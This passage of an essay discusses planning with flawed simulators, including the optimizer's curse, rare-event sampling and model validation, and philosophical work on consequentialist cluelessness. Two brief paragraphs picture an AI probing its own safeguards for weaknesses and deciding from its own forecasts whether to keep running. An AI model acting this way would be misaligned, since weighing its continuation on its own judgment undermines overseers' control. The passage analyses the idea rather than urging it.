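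Real plans usually differ in quality. If their true quality varies as much as the errors do, the winner of 100 will look about 3.5 better than the average plan but will actually be about 1.8 better. That still makes it a good choice among the 100, but it may be worse than doing nothing. If doing nothing is as good as the average plan, and carrying out the winner brings a further penalty of 2.5, the planner should refuse the winner but will accept it because it expects a gain of 3.5. The errors also affect which plan wins when some scores are more reliable than others, because a risky new plan with a very uncertain score can easily outscore a familiar one.

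More rollouts reduce this problem if the errors come from chance. Averaging 100 rollouts for each plan cuts the overestimate for equally good plans from 2.5 to 0.25, and re-estimating the chosen plan's value with fresh rollouts removes the bias. But errors in the model affect every rollout in the same way, and a thorough search tends to find plans that these errors make look better than they are.

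In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a program to dodge fireballs inside a learned simulation of the video game Doom. The program found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. In one version, it survived for about 2,090 time steps in the simulation, close to the maximum, but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player moving at random. When the researchers made the simulation more random, the program did worse in it but survived for about 1,090 steps in the real game.

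Vonich and Hakim had to guard against something similar when they searched for starting states that improved GraphCast's forecasts. Learned weather models quickly smooth away fine-grained noise, so the search could add unrealistic noise to the starting state without making the forecast worse. They penalised such noise directly. They also cite Isaksen and colleagues, who found in 2005 that, in physics-based models, the changes to the starting state that gave the best two-day forecasts often made the first 12 hours worse. That would be odd if the changes had brought the starting state closer to the truth.

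### Storms stronger than any in the data

Planners often care most about events that are missing from the record. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether FourCastNet, a learned weather model, could forecast such events. They trained several versions of it on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, while another had none of the tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the stronger part of the five-category scale. They then used both to forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

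The version trained without strong storms could not forecast them accurately. Apparently it had not learned from weaker storms how strong a storm could get. Yet it forecast ordinary global weather about as well as the full version, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

Other versions were trained on data that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, so they must have learned from storms elsewhere. The model therefore seems to fail when its training data contain no similar event anywhere. FourCastNet is now old, but the researchers expected the result to apply to other models because those models learn in similar ways. Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) still list unprecedented extremes among the known failures of learned weather models.

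### Searching for rare disasters

A good model can also fail to show a disaster because the planner hasn't run it enough times. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 rollouts will contain one disaster on average and none at all about 37 per cent of the time. *Rare-event sampling* concentrates the computing on rollouts that are heading towards the event. One form of it, called *splitting*, works like this for a flood:

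1. Run 1,000 rollouts and keep those in which the river reaches a first warning level, say 100 of them.
2. Make copies of these until there are 1,000 again, give each a slightly different random disturbance, and continue.
3. Keep the ones that reach a second, higher level, and repeat until some reach flood level.
4. Multiply the shares that passed each level to get the probability of a flood.

If a tenth of the rollouts pass each of four levels, the estimated probability is 1 in 10,000. Under ideal conditions, the standard error of the estimate from these 4,000 partial rollouts is about 19 per cent of the probability. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 full rollouts for the same accuracy. In practice the gain is smaller, because copies of the same rollout resemble each other. In 2018, Francesco Ragone, Jeroen Wouters and Freddy Bouchet used a related method to study extreme heat waves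 in a climate model, and reported that it was more than a hundred times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

The method could improve the test of the AI's safeguards. The AI could find weaknesses that ordinary runs would miss by repeatedly copying the runs in which the safeguards came closest to failing, instead of counting breaches in 10,000 separate runs.

However, it can't correct the model's errors. If someone applied it to the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms, it would keep selecting the strongest storms the network could produce. If the network never produced a Category 5 storm, the estimated probability would be zero, however long the search. A physics-based model might do better, because the laws governing air and moisture still apply to a storm that nobody has seen, although its approximations for clouds may not hold.

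### Checking a simulator against reality

The farmer could have discovered the faulty rule by repeating the survey after one year, with the same precision as the first. Every rollout gives a population of about 0.840 at that point, but the true value is about 0.837. The farmer would have detected the difference ten years before the beetles came as a surprise. The most basic check is therefore to make forecasts, wait, and count how often the actual outcome falls outside the range of the rollouts. The forecasts should reach as far ahead as the decision requires, since a model that predicts well one day ahead may still fail ten days ahead.

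For rare events, such a record would take far too long to collect. To show with 95 per cent confidence that something fails less than once in 1,000 trials, we would need about 3,000 real trials without a failure, which is impractical for something like a dam. Engineers can still test the parts, and compare the number of near misses in the simulation with the real number. They can also leave out the most extreme events while building a model, as in the FourCastNet test, and then check whether it predicts them.

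A controller also has to know what its own actions will do, which an accurate forecast of the undisturbed system doesn't show. A model could forecast storms well by learning that they usually follow a falling barometer. A planner that used this model to prevent storms might then try pushing the needle up. To rule out this mistake, someone has to try actions on the real system, preferably chosen at random, and compare the results with the model's predictions. Kent and colleagues did this when they disturbed their circuit at random before learning to control it.

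The plan that a search ranks highest needs a separate test, since it may score well only because of errors in the model. A second model can reveal this, but only if it doesn't share those errors. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, for example, may share errors. A small real-world trial is better evidence, if the planner can stop it without much harm.

The accuracy the simulator needs depends on the decision. For example, the farmer's estimate of the long-run chance of damage could be double the true value without changing the decision to buy nets. A planner can work out this margin in advance and check whether the model's past errors were smaller.

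An AI testing its own safeguards could do some of these checks. For example, it could predict how often hackers would break into a component and compare that with how often they did. But it couldn't check a hundred-year forecast against what actually happened before deciding whether to keep running. For the slow interactions that worried the defender, it would have to rely on a model it had tested only over much shorter periods.

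## Whether choosing well requires knowing the distant consequences

A thermostat works well if the room stays at 20 degrees, whatever happens to the rest of the world. Someone who wants to make the world better has a goal with no such boundary and no end date. According to *consequentialism*, the right act is the one with the best consequences, and effects a thousand years from now count as much as effects tomorrow. Nobody can foresee most of these effects, so it is hard to see how anyone could tell which acts are right.

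### A life spared long ago

James Lenman turned this into an objection to consequentialism in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagines a bandit, Richard, who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Craig's *Consequentialism and the Problem of Evil* (2015) includes a reader's version in which killing her might have been even worse, because a different chain of marriages would have led to Malcolm the Truly Appalling, who would have conquered the world.

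MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a handout for an ethics course, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. An act that changes who will exist has enormous effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many morally important acts change who will exist, and a great many trivial acts lead to others that do.
3. The foreseeable consequences of all these acts are therefore a tiny part of their actual consequences.
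4. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. If consequentialism is true, we can therefore hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly.
6. Hitler changed who would exist on a vast scale when he began the Holocaust.
7. If consequentialism is true, we can therefore hardly tell whether he acted wrongly.
8. But we can tell.
9. Consequentialism is therefore false.

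Some consequentialists accept that we know very little about which acts are right, but deny that this makes consequentialism false. In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world, which few people treat as proof that the external world doesn't exist. This defence doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

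Craig, a theologian, concludes that we should follow moral principles we can know without looking into the future. This does not fully avoid the problem of unknown consequences, because most moral theories give consequences some weight, and many include a rule against causing serious harm. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, recounts an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that such a rule could forbid almost everything, since almost any act will eventually lead to somebody being harmed.

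### Ripples and random walks

Earlier writers hoped we could ignore remote effects. In 1903 G. E. Moore cautiously suggested that the effects of two alternative acts probably become almost equally good after a while. J. J. C. Smart was more confident in 1973 and compared remote effects to the last ripples from a stone dropped in a pond.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, replies that an action's effects grow instead of fading. Suppose someone stops to help an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. Even a tiny delay probably means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do then follows partly from the decision to help.

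The distant effects of an act can outweigh its immediate benefit even when they are as likely to be good as bad. Suppose helping brings a benefit of 1 and also makes each of 10,000 later events better or worse by 1, with equal probability. The good and bad changes largely offset each other, but the remainder has an average size of about 80, so the chance that helping makes the world better overall is only 50.4 per cent. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident about which of two acts will actually have the better consequences.

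### What makes an act right and how to choose it

A consequentialist can answer that a good choice doesn't have to be the one that turns out best. The philosopher Frank Jackson gave a well-known example in 1991. A doctor can treat a skin complaint with any of three drugs. Drug A will relieve most of it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which. She should prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would have a better result.

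The standard for whether an act is right (the *criterion of rightness*) can therefore differ from the method people should use to choose an act (the *decision procedure*). For example, a consequentialist could say that an act's actual results determine whether it is right, but that people should choose acts by their expected utility.

Lenman objects that a consequentialist could justify judging acts by their expected results only by showing that doing so actually produces the best results, and nobody can know that either. The MIT handout suggests there may be independent grounds for judging acts this way, because morality may be about what people can reasonably do with what they know.

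Joanna Burch-Brown gave a statistical answer in 2014, arguing that we can have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. The example of the old woman shows how this could work. If 40,000 people each help someone, the foreseeable benefits add up to 40,000. The unforeseen effects of one act have a standard deviation of 100, but if the effects of different acts are independent, the standard deviation of their total is only 20,000, and the whole pattern has about a 98 per cent chance of doing more good than harm.

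The acts all affect the same future, so their effects are unlikely to be fully independent. Repetition also can't remove a bias in those effects. If each act did an average of 2 units of unnoticed harm, 40,000 of them would do about 80,000 units of unnoticed harm in total.

### When unknown effects cancel in expectation

Greaves thinks expected utility deals with the old woman's case even if she is the only person anyone ever helps. Suppose we see a one in a billion chance that helping her will lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, which would be 10 billion times as bad as helping her is good. But not helping her could also lead to a dictator, by an equally plausible chain of events.

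| | Foreseeable benefit | Expected harm from a dictator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Walk past | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The expected value of helping is higher by exactly 1, and would be even if the dictator were a thousand times worse or more likely. The actual effects almost certainly won't cancel out, but their contributions to the difference in expected value do. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and considers it harmless.

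Chaos makes it easier to ignore these effects. In the beetle example, an act that slightly changed the starting population would change what happened in year 30, but we would have no reason to expect the result to be better or worse.

Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more evidence for one than another. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If someone takes a book from a shelf and we know nothing about its colour, the probability that it is red seems to be one half when we list the possibilities as "red" and "not red", but one quarter when we list them as red, blue, green and yellow.

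Greaves accepts that the general principle of indifference fails but thinks some restricted version must be true. Medical researchers, for example, often start their calculations by treating several possibilities as equally likely. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, Mason (2004) argues that we cannot defend the principle independently, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether.

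Friederich points out that the probabilities in the old woman's case aren't exactly equal, because someone who helps her is more likely to become her friend or fall in love with her son. He therefore proposes the looser test of whether we have any reason to expect the unforeseen effects of one act to be substantially better than those of the other.

He also thinks the way an act causes its effects usually matters. Pressing a light switch turns on a lamp in almost any circumstances. But helping the old woman leads to a particular child only because countless other things happen in just the right way. Effects that depend so delicately on circumstances rarely give us a reason to favour either act.

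### When they do not cancel

Greaves worries mainly about effects that we have some reason to expect. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out bed nets, and charity evaluators recommend it mainly because the nets prevent the deaths of young children. But saving children also affects population size. Some people argue that a larger population would do great harm, others that it would do great good, and it isn't clear how to weigh their arguments. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*. We can't appeal to symmetry here, because the arguments on the two sides are quite different.

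Suppose a donation saves one life, which we count as a benefit of 1. Its effects through population will be worth either +20 or −20, and the probability that they are good is p. The expected value of donating is then

1 + 20p − 20(1 − p) = 40p − 19

| p | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of donating | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

A donor who settles on p = 0.5 should donate. But if the evidence only narrows p to a range from 0.4 to 0.6, donating is better at one end of the range and worse at the other, so neither choice is better across the whole range. The donor could take the average of the range, but that would require deciding how much weight to give each value of p, and the evidence doesn't determine those weights either.

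A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to make a decision. If the beetle farmer knew only that the chance of damage was between 0.15 and 0.3, nets would still be worth buying, because the whole range is above 0.1. The donor can't decide because the donor's range includes values on both sides of 0.475.

Being unable to compare two options is also different from finding them equally good. If donating and not donating were equally good, donating to a slightly more effective charity would be better than not donating. But even if the donation saved two lives instead of one, its expected value would range from −2 to +6, and the donor still couldn't tell whether donating was better.

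Decision theorists disagree about what the donor may do. The *maximality rule* allows any option unless another one is better under every probability in the range, so the donor could give or keep the money. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that this rule is hard to reconcile with many priority rankings by *effective altruists*, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources. For example, the rule may not favour giving to the Against Malaria Foundation over granting the wishes of sick children.

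Critics object that the rule gives too much influence to the edge of the range. With a range from 0.48 to 0.6, the donor should give, but if we lower the bottom to 0.47, the rule no longer requires it. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, so including an extreme value can be arbitrary. This seems right, so using a range doesn't fully avoid the arbitrariness of a single number.

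Greaves isn't sure how serious the problem is. Decisions about which job to take or whether to have children have the same structure, and most people make them without feeling paralysed. But that may only show that they are used to choosing without good reasons.

### Ignoring what we cannot compare

David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen argue in *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020) that people can rationally use simple rules that leave out most long-term effects. One such rule might be to give to the charity with the best measured results. Jiang and colleagues were able to show that a shorter planning horizon helped a program that had little data, because they knew the true rewards. We can't check a charity rule this way because nobody knows the total consequences of a donation.

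Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose setting some consequences aside. In one version, we leave out everyone for whom we can't say which option is better, then add up the effects on the rest. The child who sleeps under the net is clearly better off. If the effects on everyone else are unclear, we should donate.

Leaving out the people for whom we can't tell whether an act is good or bad can mislead us when the effects on different people are connected. Suppose an act benefits Cara by 1. It also harms either Ann or Bob by 5 and benefits the other by 1, and the chance that Ann is the one harmed could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. We can't say whether the act is good or bad for Ann, or for Bob. If we leave them both out, the act looks good because it benefits Cara. But Ann and Bob together are certain to be worse off by 4, so the act does more harm than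 good.

The other version, described in *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), avoids this mistake. We look for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here the largest such group is all three people, who lose 3 in total.

### How predictable influence decays

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022), Christian Tarsney examines another reason the distant future might lose its importance. *Longtermism* is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. Moore and Smart thought that an act's effects would fade. In Tarsney's model, the effects can stay large forever, but we become less able to predict their direction.

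Suppose an act has a probability p of putting the world into a better state, which is worth v a year for as long as it lasts. In any year there is a small chance r that some later event wipes out the difference. For example, a disaster might destroy a civilisation that the act had saved, or the world might reach the better state without the act. The chance that the difference survives for t years is exp(−rt), so it lasts an average of 1/r years. The expected benefit is

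p × v / r

If p is one in a million, v is 10,000 lives a year and r is 1 per cent, the act saves one life on average. If r is 0.01 per cent, it saves 100. Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space, so that the value at stake grows roughly as the cube of time. In that case, dividing r by 10 multiplies the expected benefit by about 10,000 instead of 10.

But nobody knows r. Suppose we are 99.9 per cent sure that it is 1 per cent a year, but think there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it is only one in a million. Without any growth, the expected benefit is then about 11 lives, and 10 of those come from the 0.1 per cent chance. Tarsney therefore reaches a mixed conclusion. The case for longtermism looks strong if we maximise expected value, but on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

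Greaves later recommended choosing acts mainly for their expected long-term effects, as a response to complex cluelessness. Friederich doubts that this helps, because serious attempts to shape the distant future are especially likely to backfire. This doubt matters for Tarsney's formula because, if the act could also put the world into a worse lasting state, p has to be the chance of improvement minus the chance of harm. When both chances are about one in a million, we may not know whether p is positive.

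### Effects that nobody has thought of

So far, the donor has known the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) summarises a series of essays about a deeper problem, which DiGiovanni calls *unawareness*. We haven't thought of some of the possible outcomes, and we describe the others too vaguely to say how good they would be. For example, "people settle other planets" covers futures that range from wonderful to terrible.

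DiGiovanni argues that we have no impartial grounds for preferring any act to any other. To have such grounds, we would need a reason to expect that a version of ourselves who could evaluate every consequence would give one act a higher expected value. DiGiovanni holds that our understanding of total consequences is too coarse to give us that reason for any pair of acts.

DiGiovanni says we can't assume that the effects we haven't thought of are equally likely to favour either act, because discovering one new effect should change what we expect of the rest. People may also tend to notice effects that interest them, so the undiscovered effects needn't resemble the known ones.

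Critics reply that our intuitions about which acts do more good are worth following even if they are only slightly better than chance. If the stakes are equal either way, being right 51 per cent of the time is enough. DiGiovanni answers that we have no direct evidence that these intuitions are better than chance at judging total consequences. If all we can say is that they are right between 45 and 55 per cent of the time, we face the donor's problem again.

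Another objection is that we overlook things in ordinary decisions too, but don't conclude that we are clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni replies that we can trust our judgement if we understand how an outcome comes about and have often succeeded in similar cases. A doctor treating an infection meets both conditions. DiGiovanni thinks nobody meets them when the outcome includes space settlement or the development of superintelligence.

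DiGiovanni's conclusion implies that we have no impartial reason to prefer preventing a massacre to starting one. Lenman considered a similar result absurd enough to refute consequentialism. DiGiovanni accepts the implication but points out that we still have other reasons, such as honesty and compassion. Someone who is surer that massacres do harm than that we need to compare every consequence could reasonably reject his first premise instead.

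### What feedback cannot correct

Feedback works in the doubling system because the controller can always take the next measurement. Someone who donates today can't measure the population in 2200 and adjust the donation. Millner and Heyen, in arguing for short forecasts, also assume a decision-maker who can keep adjusting.

Learning from an effect also requires knowing what caused it. From about 1940, American doctors gave many pregnant women DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked it to a vaginal cancer in some of these women's daughters. They noticed the connection because this cancer was almost unknown in young women. If DES had slightly increased the risk of a common disease instead, doctors might have prescribed it for much longer. The effects of helping the old woman are even harder to learn from, because nobody will ever see what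 would have happened if she had crossed alone.

Later generations can correct a problem without knowing its cause, just as the feedback controller doesn't need to know what pushed x off target. If future governments keep the population near some target, a donation today may have little lasting effect on its size. This is probably the best defence of Moore and Smart, but it works only for things that later people measure, can change, and want to steer in a direction we would approve of.

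### When near-term evidence is enough

The donor's example shows how small the uncertainty has to be before the near-term benefit can settle the choice. Let b be that benefit, and let the later effects be worth either +S or −S. Suppose the probability that they are good lies within δ of one half. In the worst case, the expected value of donating is

b − 2Sδ

Donating is therefore better under every probability in the range as long as 2Sδ is less than b. With b = 1 and S = 20, δ has to be below 0.025, but the range from 0.4 to 0.6 has a δ of 0.1. If the later effects were worth only 4 in either direction, donating would be better throughout that range.

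Evidence can reduce S. For example, if parents have fewer children when more of them survive, saving a child may change the population very little. Researchers can study this by comparing birth rates before and after child mortality falls. Later correction would also reduce S, as would the decay in Tarsney's model if r were high enough.

Researchers could also find evidence about whether later effects are likely to be good or bad. If countries that reduced child mortality usually became richer and better governed in the following decades, and there was good reason to think the first change helped cause the second, a health programme's early results would help predict its later ones. Researchers would need records long enough to include both, and the same causes would have to be at work today. Such records might cover fifty or a hundred years, but no one has records of a health programme's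 effects over a thousand years.
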